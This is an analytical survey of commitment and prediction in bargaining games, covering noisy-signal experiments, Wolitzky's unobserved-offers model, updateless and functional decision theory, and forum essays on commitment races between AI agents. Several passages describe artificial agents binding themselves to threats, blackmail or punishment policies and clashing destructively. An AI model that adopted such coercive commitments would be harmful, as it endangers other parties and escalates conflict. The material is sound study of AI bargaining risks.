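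Suppose that 2% of leaders always play S and another 2% always play C, out of habit, while the rest are rational. Whatever the follower expects the rational leaders to do, it will think S at least 67% likely after seeing s and C at least 67% likely after seeing c, so it matches what it sees. A rational leader then gets 4.98 from playing S and 4.02 from playing C, so all the rational leaders play S, and the equilibrium in which moving first gives the leader no advantage disappears.

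Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also give an example in which the follower either sees the move perfectly or sees nothing, and the leader doesn't know which. If the chance that the follower sees the move is at least 75%, the leader makes the committing move in the only pure equilibrium. Followers who see nothing respond the same way as those who see the move, because they can work out what the leader did.

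Kim's *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals* instead changes how the follower interprets rare events. Under the standard requirement, a player must keep believing the expected move was made if that move could have produced the observation, however improbably. Kim compares this to reading "momentu" as a misspelling of "memento" because one expected that word, when "momentum" is far more likely. In Kim's version, the follower must keep its expectation only if the observation's probability under the expected move is above some small threshold. Below the threshold, it may believe anything.

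With a threshold of 5%, a follower who expects S and sees c may conclude that the leader played C. The follower can then match whatever it sees, which makes S the leader's best move. But a follower who expects C may keep believing that the leader played C after seeing s, so the equilibrium without an advantage also survives. The repair also fails in this example if the threshold is lower than the error rate. Kim cites experiments in which people depart from the standard rules of probability after unlikely events. Ordinary doubt about the leader seems a better explanation, because it leads to the same behaviour without changing those rules, and enough doubt rules out the equilibrium without an advantage.

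The possible size of the errors also matters. In Bagwell's example, any move can produce any observation, so the follower can always blame an error. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, studied two firms that choose quantities from a continuous range, where the second firm's observation can be off by only a small amount. If the second firm sees something far from what it expected, it has to accept that the first firm did something else. They proved that when the largest possible error is small enough, the first firm gets nearly its full advantage in every equilibrium that requires sensible responses to unexpected observations. Similarly, if a clerk might confuse a demand for $7 with one for $6.90, but never with one for $5, A could not attribute a difference between $5 and $7 to the clerk's error.

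### What people do with a noisy observation

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction with students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure as his. The leader earned 4.80 German marks if both played S and 3.20 if both played C. Players kept the same role throughout and never met the same opponent twice.

In the noisy conditions, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower responded, then opened the envelope to see what the leader had chosen.

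| Accuracy of the signal | Rounds | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Noise of 10% discouraged leaders from playing S at first, but they moved towards it as they gained experience, whereas Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts a move towards C. Leaders played S less often when the signal was perfect than when it was 99% accurate. Huck and Müller think the students with the perfect signal got bored because their game was simpler, and started trying things out.

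The followers' choices show why committing was worthwhile. In the pure equilibrium, followers would ignore the signal and always play C. But in the noisy games, followers who saw s played C in only 16 of just over 200 cases (about 8%), compared with about 10% when the signal was perfect.

Huck and Müller could not reject the mixed equilibrium using the last rounds, and they suggest that experienced players may have reached it. But those rounds contain very few c signals. In their tables for all rounds of the noisy games, followers who saw c answered with S only about 14% of the time. The mixed equilibrium requires about 49% with the 99% signal and 38% with the 90% signal. Most followers seem instead to have treated the signal as accurate, which is also how Huck and Müller explain the leaders' success.

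It was sensible for followers to act on the signal, because leaders were never predictable enough for a follower to gain by trusting its prediction instead. A follower gains by ignoring a c signal only if leaders play S more than 99% of the time when the signal is 99% accurate, or more than 90% of the time when it is 90% accurate. Over the whole experiment, leaders played S 83% of the time with the more accurate signal, and 51% and 71% of the time in the two sessions with the less accurate one. Each player had only two options, though, and Huck and Müller thought that more options might lead to results between the two predictions.

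### Paying to look

A listener who is confident in its prediction may not bother to check what the other side actually chose. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied contests such as two lobbies spending money to win a favourable law. The second lobby can pay a small fee to find out what the first has spent. If it has already worked out the amount, even a tiny fee is a waste. The first lobby knows the second won't look, so it spends what it would have spent if they had chosen at the same time.

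Randomising cannot help the first lobby. In these contests each side has a single best level of spending, however likely it thinks the other is to look, so the first lobby is never indifferent between two levels and cannot keep the second uncertain. Randomising can help the first mover in games with a few separate options, as Várdy had shown in 2004. For instance, with Bagwell's payoffs and a fee of 0.01 for looking, in one equilibrium the leader plays S 99% of the time, while the follower pays to look half the time and otherwise plays S without looking. Compared with playing S, playing C gives the leader 1 more if the follower doesn't look and 1 less if it does, so the leader is indifferent between them. Looking gains the follower 1 in the 1% of cases where the leader played C, which on average just covers the fee.

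However, the first player keeps the full advantage of going first when the second pays to see how well the first did instead of how hard it tried. A long jumper may be able to work out how much effort a rival will make, but not how far the rival will jump, because luck also plays a part, so it is worth paying a small fee to find out. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the result for contests to standard models of competition between firms, and finds that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational.

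So a sealed demand helps B only if A has a reason to find out what it is. A reputation for always demanding 5 could hurt B the one time it commits to 7, because A would see no point in checking.

### Offers that the other side cannot see clearly

The follower in Bagwell's example always has one best answer, but a bargainer who receives a final offer that leaves it nothing does equally well by accepting or refusing. Wolitzky (2023) uses this indifference in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* to explain how bargaining can fail even though each side knows exactly what the other wants.

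In Wolitzky's model, a claimant takes a share x of a pie of size 1. The responder gets a noisy reading of x, then accepts or rejects. If it accepts, the claimant gets x and the responder gets 1 − x. If it rejects, both get nothing. The claimant can also take more than the whole pie (x > 1), which leaves the responder worse off accepting than rejecting. The model is meant for claims made through actions, such as building on a disputed island or running a factory that pollutes, where the other side can see roughly what has happened but not exactly how much it will lose by tolerating it.

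The responder cannot always accept, because the claimant would then claim more than the whole pie and the responder would do better to reject. The claimant also cannot settle on a moderate claim such as 0.9. A responder who correctly expected 0.9 would attribute any high reading to noise and accept, as Bagwell's follower would, so the claimant could claim more without risk.

A claim of exactly 1 is the only one the responder can sometimes accept in equilibrium. The responder then gets nothing whether it accepts or rejects, so it is willing to accept low readings and reject high ones, and the risk of rejection keeps the claimant from taking more. If F(x) is the probability that the responder accepts a claim of x, the claimant's average payoff is x × F(x). This must be highest at x = 1, where the gain from a slightly larger claim exactly offsets the extra risk of rejection.

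When the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pie, this condition gives agreement about 95% of the time. The responder accepts any claim that looks smaller than about 1.17. Agreement falls to 70% if the standard deviation is half the pie, and to 38% if it is the whole pie. (Wolitzky reports the 70% for a variance of 0.5, but the condition gives that figure for a standard deviation of 0.5. With a variance of 0.5, agreement is about 56%.)

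Whenever the responder rejects a claim in this equilibrium, the claimant has taken exactly what the responder predicted. Both would be better off if the claimant took a penny less and could prove it. Just telling the responder doesn't help, because the claimant would say it had taken little whatever it had done. In other equilibria, the responder expects an excessive claim and rejects everything, so the claimant has no reason to claim less.

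The model depends on an indifferent responder choosing to reject at just the right readings. Wolitzky offers some support for this. If the reading itself matters slightly to the responder, as when a factory's emissions in its first month also indicate those in its second, only one equilibrium remains, close to the one above. But if how much the responder values agreement varies at random, the only pure equilibrium has the claimant taking as much as it can. The prediction that some offers must fail is therefore better supported than the exact rates.

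### Who gains from clearer offers?

With a single offer, the claimant gets the whole benefit of being easier to read. Its average payoff equals the probability of agreement, which rises as the noise falls, while the responder's average payoff stays at zero.

If two players take turns making offers, each gains when the other can read its offers more clearly or when it can read the other's offers less clearly. This holds in each player's best and worst equilibria among those in which both players use the same rule every round. To see why, consider a simpler case in which the pie loses 10% of its value each round. If every offer arrives, the first player can ask for about 53% of the pie. If half of the second player's offers were lost, the first player could ask for about 76%, because the second player would gain less from refusing and making its own offer.

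Wolitzky's example is a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive, which sends its partners clear contracts and gives little attention to what they send back. Schelling had made a similar point about people known to be out of reach, since nobody can talk them out of a commitment. The inattention helps only if the other side knows about it. Clearer offers alone do not always produce agreement. When the noise on both sides is as large as the pie, the responder accepts less than 10% of offers if it can make a counter-offer, compared with 38% if it cannot.

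When the same two sides meet repeatedly, it also matters whether the claimant knows what the responder saw. If both see the reading and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any division. The claimant takes the agreed share and the responder rejects readings above a cutoff. A rejection may end cooperation for good, but accepting a reading above the cutoff will, and this threat keeps the responder from letting high readings pass.

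If only the responder sees the reading, nobody else can tell when it has ignored a reading that suggests an excessive claim. A responder that expected a moderate claim would therefore accept every time, and the claimant would take everything. Wolitzky proves this for strategies based on what both sides know plus the responder's latest reading, and leaves open whether more complicated strategies could do better. A side that wants to deter excessive claims can gain by making its observations public. Companies and governments often do the opposite by concealing that hackers have broken into their systems.

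## Who gains when one bargainer can predict the other?

Being able to work out B's demand exactly, with no error from a clerk's mistake or a blurred observation, can hurt A. In the demand game, it can leave A with a single dollar.

### A person against a perfect predictor

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, retell a version of the game that Slepnev described in 2011. B is a person, and A is an artificial agent that can simulate B completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10, under the usual rule. B doesn't know how A works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. B reasons that if B writes 9, A will foresee this and write 1. So B writes 9, and A does write 1. Soares and Fallenstein find the result uncomfortable because greater predictive power has made A worse off.

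A predicted correctly (p = a = 9) and made its best response. A's trouble is that its prediction follows B's choice wherever it goes, so B has the same advantage as a player who moves first in full view of the other. (Even so, B couldn't safely write 10, because A would then get nothing whatever it did and might not write 0.)

B sent no message, so there was no signalled action. B also gave up no options and could have written 5 until the last moment. Bargainers who want to commit themselves normally have to restrict their own later choice and then get the other side to notice, but here A's prediction replaced both steps.

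Readers commenting on the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* disagreed about whether to call this a commitment. One objection was that B had simply made a move. The reply was that the difference doesn't matter to A, who can't hope for a low demand from either a predictable B or a committed B. Another comment pointed out that B had also made a correct prediction. B's prediction took much less work, because A had to simulate a person, while B only had to know that A predicts well and then takes whatever is left.

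A high demand can earn more on average than a modest one even if the predictor is imperfect. One comment works through a smaller game in which two players share $3 and each asks for 1 or 2. Asking for 1 always succeeds, while asking for 2 succeeds only if the predictor predicts it, so asking for 2 earns more on average if the predictor is right more than half the time. With $10 and a choice between 9 and 5, the predictor has to be right more than 5/9 of the time, or about 56%.

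That calculation assumes that A treats its best guess as certain. If A allows for its own errors, it will write 1 rather than 5 only when it is more than 80% sure that B has written 9. B's extreme demand is therefore safe only if A predicts well and knows that it does.

### What policy should the predictor follow?

The agent in Slepnev's game uses updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent looks for the best policy, a rule that fixes its action for every situation it may meet. It judges policies as if it had not yet learned which situation it is in.

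Soares and Fallenstein describe a case of blackmail. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a trading program at least $150 million each, unless the program pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher can predict the program perfectly and will release the virus only if the program is going to pay. A program that decides after the release will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million or more. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the program's policy is to refuse, the researcher never releases it. So whether being predictable helps or hurts an agent depends on its policy.

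The same theory leaves A with $1. The version that Soares and Fallenstein discuss checks the possible results from best to worst, looking for a proof that some policy leads to each. A can simulate B, so it can prove that B writes 9. Given that, no policy earns A more than $1. When choosing a policy, A would ignore what it observes, but it treats what it has computed as settled.

This would be the right answer if B's demand were fixed. A should take the dollar against a simple program that writes 9 whoever it is playing. But B writes 9 only because of what it expects A to do. The comments on the forum post draw the same distinction, noting that a player like B would stop making the high demand against a poor predictor, while the simple program would continue.

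A might therefore do better with the policy "write 5 whatever I predict." The table gives B's payoff first.

| | B expects A to give way, and writes 9 | B expects A to insist on 5, and writes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 9, 1 | 5, 5 |
| A insists on 5 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

In each column, insisting earns A no more than giving way, and in the first column it earns less. A gains from insisting only if doing so moves B from the first column to the second. This requires B to predict A, so A's skill at predicting B does not help.

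B will write 5 rather than 9 if B thinks there is more than a 4/9 chance (about 44%) that A insists. If B wrongly believes that A will write 1, and so writes 9, but A's policy is to write 5, both get nothing even though A predicted B's choice perfectly.

A gains from a policy of insisting only if enough opponents can recognise it. Suppose a fraction s of them can tell which policy A has, and the others assume that it gives way. A then earns 5s on average by insisting and 1 by giving way, so insisting is better if more than one opponent in five can recognise the policy. Just above that threshold, A would still waste the whole $10 against nearly four opponents in five. A could also give way some of the time, if it did so rarely enough that opponents don't gain by demanding 9.

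### When both sides can foresee each other

If both players can predict each other, each can try to be the one whose stubbornness the other foresees. Suppose A can cheat B, and B can then punish A at a cost to B. If A doesn't cheat, each gets $5. If A cheats and B lets it pass, A gets $8 and B gets $2. If B punishes A, A gets nothing and B gets $1.

Once A has cheated, punishing would only cost B another dollar, so a B who decides at that point won't punish. A expects this and cheats. An updateless B reasons that if A can foresee B's policy, a policy of punishing will stop A from cheating, and B will keep $5 without ever punishing A.

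A can reason the same way. If A's policy is to cheat no matter what it foresees, and B foresees that, B will see that punishing is pointless and A will get 8.

| | B's policy is to punish | B's policy is to let it pass |
|---|---|---|
| A's policy is to cheat | A 0, B 1 | A 8, B 2 |
| A's policy is not to cheat | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 |

"Don't cheat" and "punish" are best responses to each other, and so are "cheat" and "let it pass." B doesn't have to punish every time to keep A honest, because A does better by not cheating once the chance of punishment is above 3/8. Foresight doesn't determine which of these equilibria the players reach. If each player expects the other to foresee its choice and give way, A cheats and B punishes, leaving A with 0 and B with 1.

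Game theorists often narrow down the possible outcomes of such games by requiring each player's strategy to be the best one at every point, including points the players never reach. Only cheating without punishment meets this requirement, because once B has lost $3, B does better not to punish. The requirement makes sense if A can observe only B's actions, since B's earlier resolutions then affect neither player, but it is harder to justify if A can read the resolutions themselves. Without the requirement, a game in which A moves first becomes one in which both players choose policies at the same time, and more outcomes are possible.

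### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem*, a forum essay, describes what might happen if agents like these could also bind themselves to a choice. It concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how those consequences came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a threat it finds credible. If two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does, so both want to commit as early as possible.

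Which agent is "first" here depends on how much each had learned about the other when it chose, not on clock time. If A makes a commitment on Monday and B binds itself on Tuesday without having heard of it, A's commitment doesn't influence B. A commitment can also have an effect before it is made. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a blackmailer steals a program's original code, and the program then has a chance to alter itself to refuse to pay. Altering itself after the theft still protects the program, because the blackmailer can work out from the stolen code that the program would make the change.

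The essay compares the race to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. In the demand game, suppose each player can either commit blindly to 9 or wait, see what the other does and respond. If both wait, assume they settle on 5 each. A's payoff is listed first.

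| | B waits and looks | B commits to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A waits and looks | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| A commits to 9 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by committing whenever it thinks B is more than 20% likely to wait. In one equilibrium, each player commits 80% of the time, so both commit in 64% of games and each earns $1.80 on average. Each would earn $5 if both waited, but a player that expected the other to wait would commit instead.

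This can go wrong even if neither agent is greedy. In the essay's example, two artificial agents each think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

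The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both split $10 evenly when the two players value every dollar equally. If B has no use for more than $5, the Nash solution still gives each player $5, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds of $10, or $6.67, and B two thirds of $5, or $3.33. If A insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky split and B on the Nash split, each thinks the other is bullying them, and their demands total $11.67, which is more than the $10 available.

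One objection is that no intelligent agent would make such a foolish commitment. The essay answers that the pressure to commit early acts on agents before they are wise enough to see the problem. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each would benefit from committing sooner. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. The essay replies that people can't bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas a program might do so by editing its code. It adds that reputation may restrain powerful programs less than it restrains people.

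These replies make a race conceivable but don't show that one is likely. The essay's author described its claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, though a later note adds that they have stood the test of time. The argument also assumes, without explaining why, that a late agent will want to learn what an early one has committed to, even though it will regret learning this. An agent that foresaw that regret might avoid finding out.

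### Why refuse to look at the other side's plan?

DiGiovanni analyzes that decision in *Taboo “equilibrium”*. The setting is from DiGiovanni's 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, in which two artificial agents each choose a program to bargain for them. A program can make its demand depend on what it learns about the other side's program. Before choosing, each agent can open or close the channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments.

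Suppose A has registered its program on a server that both sides trust, and B can read it before choosing its own. Reading it would let B avoid a clash, but A's program may contain a clause that raises A's demand if B has read it. This clause makes sense for A, because if B looked, it probably did so to fit its demand to A's. If A can't write such a clause, it can get the same effect by watching the server and registering a high demand as soon as B has looked.

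B therefore has to choose between a safe but poor deal and a risky one. Suppose A demands 7 if B looks, so B gets 3 for certain. If B demands 5 without looking, it gets 5 if A's program demands no more than 5 from those who don't look, and nothing otherwise. B expects to do better by not looking if it thinks the chance of getting 5 is above 60%.

The follower in Morgan and Várdy's contests didn't look because it would have had to pay to learn what it already knew. B might choose not to look even if looking is free and B doesn't know what A will demand, because A can react to B's looking.

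B could instead leave the server alone and choose a program that lowers its demand if there is a conflict. The program might first demand 5, then drop to 3 if A's demand is incompatible with 5. But A then has a reason to demand 7 from any such program. If B's program drops to whatever A leaves, A has a reason to demand 9. If B is willing to risk a conflict, it may prefer a program that doesn't lower its demand.

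DiGiovanni notes an exception for programs that renegotiate, but not with partners that raised their demands because they expected renegotiation. Such partners get no renegotiation, so this kind of flexibility doesn't encourage higher demands.

An agent may also close its channel to gain time. Suppose A plans to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove this to B. Meanwhile, B might commit to a high demand, but only if B expects A to hear of it and adapt. A can remove B's reason to commit by visibly closing its channel. The danger is that B may close its own channel for the same reason.

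Information about A's program harms B only if A would treat B worse for having or using it, and A may have no reason to do so with some kinds of information. Phrases such as "moving first" and "avoiding exploitation" can obscure these details. For example, DiGiovanni describes an agent that wrongly infers that it should ignore every proposal for making conflict less damaging, because responding would mean moving second.

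DiGiovanni concludes that game theorists shouldn't assume that such agents will reach an equilibrium. Equilibrium depends on correct expectations, and here each side may have a reason not to acquire the evidence it needs to form them. Bargainers could still learn about each other from past behaviour, and Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that under certain conditions such learning leads to an equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that B's past choices depended on what B then believed about others, probably with less at stake, and that it is unclear how A should extrapolate from those choices to this one. This is a good reason to doubt that the demands will always be compatible, but it doesn't establish how often they will clash. DiGiovanni explicitly does not claim that a clash is inevitable or that it is rational to risk one.

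### Will capable agents reason alike?

Agents that can't safely look at each other might still agree if they think in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a program takes the other's choice as given, defecting always earns it 1 more. But identical programs in identical situations produce the same output, so they either both get 2 or both get 1. Soares and Fallenstein therefore conclude that both should cooperate.

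*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) develops this into a general account of rational choice. An agent treats its decision as the output of a function that others may also reason about. When it imagines choosing differently, it also imagines that anyone who predicts it well would have predicted differently.

The similarity doesn't have to be complete. If the other program makes the same choice as yours with probability r, cooperating earns 2r on average and defecting earns r + 3(1 − r), so cooperating is better when r is above 75%. Two exact copies playing the demand game would write the same number, and the best number for both is 5.

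The reply to commitment races is that any agents capable enough to bargain over high stakes will resemble each other in this way. Each can then adopt a policy of demanding a fair share and resisting unfair demands, knowing that the other is doing the same. DiGiovanni (2023) gives several reasons to doubt this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*.

Two agents may endorse the same decision theory and still reach different decisions, because a theory is only part of how an agent decides. They may describe the problem differently, pay attention to different evidence, or use different shortcuts when the full calculation is too long. They may also have to commit before they become very capable.

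The best way to bargain depends on who the other bargainers are, so capable agents may not converge on one method the way they tend to on physical problems such as designing a bridge. An agent that has mostly met pushovers will have learned a different method from one that has mostly met fanatics, and both may have learned correctly. In the later post, DiGiovanni suggests that rational agents might fall into several clusters, and that only agents in the same cluster could predict each other accurately just by examining themselves.

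The prisoner's dilemma is also an easier case than bargaining because both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, so they agree on what to aim for. In the demand game, A would rather have 7 than 5, and gains if it can reason differently from B while B sticks to a fair demand. A would therefore have a motive to stop reasoning like B if it could do so without B's knowledge.

Training might make agents more alike, but it won't necessarily teach them to reason as copies should. Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse studied programs that learn by trial and error how much each action is worth, in settings where the outcome depends on what others predict the program will do. They proved that such a program can settle only on a policy whose actions are all optimal given that policy. Cooperating with a copy fails this condition, because defecting earns more if the copy will cooperate.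 An even split in the demand game meets it, because 5 is the best response to 5. These programs could therefore learn to split evenly, but they wouldn't have learned to treat their own choice as settling the other's.

If A insists on 5, B's best response is to accept 5, but this isn't enough to defend the fair policy without relying on similarity. DiGiovanni points out that A isn't choosing its own policy as a best response to B's, since that would leave A open to pressure, so A can't be confident that B will choose that way either. If B has already committed to 7 in the hope that A will adapt, both get nothing.

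DiGiovanni nevertheless doesn't expect very high demands to be normal. A fair demand is compatible with the demands of a wider range of partners, so it is less risky. The disagreement is about whether clashes between capable agents will be virtually impossible, and the arguments for similarity don't establish that.

### Can information hurt an updateless agent?

Defenders of updatelessness answer the worry about looking more directly, by arguing that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. It responds to each fact as it would have chosen to before learning it. If B's policy is to demand 5 whatever it reads on A's server, reading A's program doesn't change what B does. Someone could still punish B just for having read it, but they would have to give something up to do so.

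This reply works if A knows what kind of agent B is. A's clause demanding $7 from anyone who reads its program pays only if those who read it then give way. If B reads the program and demands $5 anyway, A loses the $5 it would otherwise have got, so A would do better to leave the clause out. But if A doesn't know B's policy, it may include the clause, and both will get nothing.

Critics of the reply accept that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but they question whether it should let its actions depend on what it learns. It has to decide this from its initial beliefs, because a decision that used the new information would already depend on it. If B reads A's program and ignores it, the effect on the bargain and the risk are the same as if B had never read it. If B's policy responds to what it reads, A may be able to exploit that. Which policy looks best depends on B's initial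 beliefs, so two updateless agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness can prevent careless commitments, if an agent can act on it and prove to others that it does. An agent that had overlooked another fair way to divide the money could correct the mistake later, as its earlier self would have wanted. But two updateless agents that both disregard each other's demands are again playing Chicken with simultaneous choices. With the payoffs in the table above, both commit to 9 if each initially thinks there is an even chance that the other will wait. Neither backs down when it learns about the other, because each has ruled out responding to that information.

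Greater intelligence might help agents solve bargaining problems that look hard to people, but some tasks become harder as the agent improves. A stronger Go program is more likely to beat a human player but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Bargaining may be similar, because an agent that is better at finding ways to cooperate is also better at finding ways to get a larger share. Neither side of the dispute has evidence that would settle which ability would grow faster.

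### Rewarding a partner for a visible fair policy

Another proposal is for A to choose a policy that gives others a reason to look at it. A would first try to agree with B on the division that A considers best for both. If A can see that B's program does its part, A does too, and B gets its full fair share. If not, A responds so that B ends up with somewhat less. B's best response is then to adopt the fair policy and make this as easy as possible for A to see. B also has no reason to avoid studying A's program, since A doesn't give B worse terms for having done so.

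This removes the incentive to stay ignorant if B considers the same division fair. If B doesn't, each may punish the other's demand as excessive. In the earlier example, A would hold B to less than $3.33 and B would hold A to less than $5. B could even adopt a policy of punishing any agent whose standard of fairness is too far from its own.

Such a clash doesn't have to destroy everything. A comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives the example of two sides that have each committed to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment shrinks the other side's share and so increases its retaliation, but the shares soon settle at 47% each (49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47), with 6% of the pie destroyed.

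The second part of the punishment is needed to discourage larger demands. Without it, a side could commit to demanding 70% in the hope that the other would give in, and would still get 49% if the other resisted. If the side claiming 70% punishes by the same formula, the second part reduces its share to 28% and leaves the other side with 9%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a gentler way to compromise, which DiGiovanni discusses. Each side starts from the division it considers fair and lists fallbacks, each a little worse for the other side and worse still for itself. A list might run from 100 each to 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two lists meet at a division that both prefer to a fight. Neither side gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness, because any concession leaves it worse off than if the other had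 accepted its original demand.

A side that expects to win without this procedure may still refuse to take part. DiGiovanni imagines an agent that is confident its opponent will back down. If the agent agrees to the procedure, the opponent learns that a clash would be less damaging and has a reason to open with a higher demand. The opponent could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the agent had refused. That is harder to verify than an ordinary commitment, because it concerns a choice the opponent never had to make.

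## How can an agent make its signals match what others predict of it?

To make its signals match others' predictions, an agent has to work out how its listener will react before it speaks. In the demand game, B can do this in four steps:

1. List what A can observe, such as the rules, B's past demands and how badly B needs the money.
2. Work out what A predicts from this evidence.
3. For each announcement B could make, work out what A would then predict and demand.
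4. Announce only a demand that would still be B's best choice after A's response.

Suppose A has often seen B settle for an even split, and treats any higher announcement as a bluff. A predicts 5 before B speaks, and still predicts 5 and demands 5 whether B announces 5 or 7. B's best choice is 5 in both cases, so it should announce 5 rather than 7 and then do what it announced.

Let P(m) be the demand A predicts after hearing the announcement m, and let R(p) be B's best demand once A has responded to a prediction of p. A matching announcement needs P(m) = m, so that A believes it, and R(m) = m, so that B still wants to carry it out. B is therefore looking for a fixed point of both functions, meaning a value that each function leaves unchanged. If B announces such a demand and then makes it, p = m = a.

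R(m) = m is Farrell and Rabin's self-committing condition in different notation. Whether P(m) = m holds depends on A's evidence, so B may have to do more than choose the right message.

### Forecasts that stay true once published

Economists faced the same problem, because publishing a forecast can change what people do. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes accurate economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections, replied that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions.

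Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out an argument that a forecast can come true even when publishing it affects the outcome. If publishing the forecast ŷ leads to the outcome R(ŷ), the forecast comes true when ŷ = R(ŷ). On a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0% to 100%, forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal at some point, so at least one forecast comes true.

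Suppose 60% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that support falls by half a point for every point the forecast is above 50%, because some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe. A forecast of 60% then produces a vote of 55%, while a forecast of 56.7% matches the vote it produces.

The correct forecast also depends on how many people believe it. If only half as many voters react, support falls by a quarter of a point for each point the forecast rises, and the correct forecast is 58%. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the 1954 argument requires forecasters to know how far people will believe them, so there may be a correct forecast that no one can find. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a more detailed model of trade under uncertainty and found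 that a correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

The 1954 papers also gave no method for finding the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives one that learns from how people respond to earlier forecasts. It lets the forecaster choose forecasts partly at random, and it works even if a small change in the forecast can change people's responses abruptly.

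### Too many matching announcements

In the bargaining problem, B's announcement replaces the forecast and B's demand replaces the vote. If A believes whatever B says, B does best to demand what it announced, so the curve for R runs along the whole diagonal. Announcements of 5, 6 and 9 would all come true, so the requirement that signals match predictions doesn't determine which one B should make.

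They differ in how much evidence A needs. Suppose A thinks B will demand either the amount it announced or 5, and B thinks A will either give way or demand 5.

| B announces | A gives way if it thinks the chance that B means it is above | B carries it out if it thinks the chance that A gives way is above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 83% |
| 7 | 40% | 71% |
| 9 | 80% | 56% |

A modest announcement is easier to make credible, because A loses little by giving way. But B also gains little if A gives way, so B needs to be more confident that A will before it risks the even split.

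Palacio-Vera finds that bank runs depend on belief in a similar way, since people withdraw their money if they expect others to. If everyone believes a forecast of a run, there will be one, even if nobody could have predicted it privately beforehand. The forecaster only has to be believed, and so does B if it wants to announce 9.

Matching is also a poor measure of how good an outcome is. Suppose an event happens with exactly the probability that a forecaster publishes. Any forecast is then correct, but a forecast of 50% leaves the forecaster with no idea what will happen, while 0% or 100% leaves no uncertainty. Perdomo proves that a forecast can match outcomes and still have the largest average squared error of any available forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give anyone a reason to question them. Similarly,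 a B that always announces 3 and always gets 3 will never see evidence that A would have accepted 5.

### When only probabilities can match

In some games, no announcement of a single action matches what others predict of the agent. Suppose A has bought a crate of goods from B. B can fill the crate or leave out $5 worth. A can pay $1 for an inspection, which always finds any shortage. If there is one, B has to supply the missing goods and pay a $10 fine to the state.

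If B announces that it will fill the crate and A believes this, A won't pay for an inspection, and B then does best to leave goods out. If B instead announces that it will leave goods out, A will inspect, and B then does best to fill the crate. So B has a reason to break either announcement once A acts on it.

B can instead announce that it will leave goods out 20% of the time. An inspection then saves A $5 in one case out of five, or $1 on average, which equals the cost of inspecting. A is indifferent, so it loses nothing by inspecting a third of the time. If it does, B gains $5 from leaving goods out in two cases out of three and loses $10 in the other, so B is also indifferent and has no incentive to depart from the 20% it announced.

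This consistency is weak, though. B has no reason of its own to stick to 20% rather than 10% or 30%. A also can't check the announcement against a single crate, since either a full crate or a short one would fit it. A would need to see many crates, or see how B makes the choice.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital where no prediction can come true. Its intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without this care and 20% of the time with it, so a prediction above 70% lowers their risk to 20%, while any other prediction leaves it at 90%. A program that learns by correcting its errors will keep crossing the threshold. A program that makes the least inaccurate prediction will choose exactly 70%, and the patients will not get the care that would have saved most of them.

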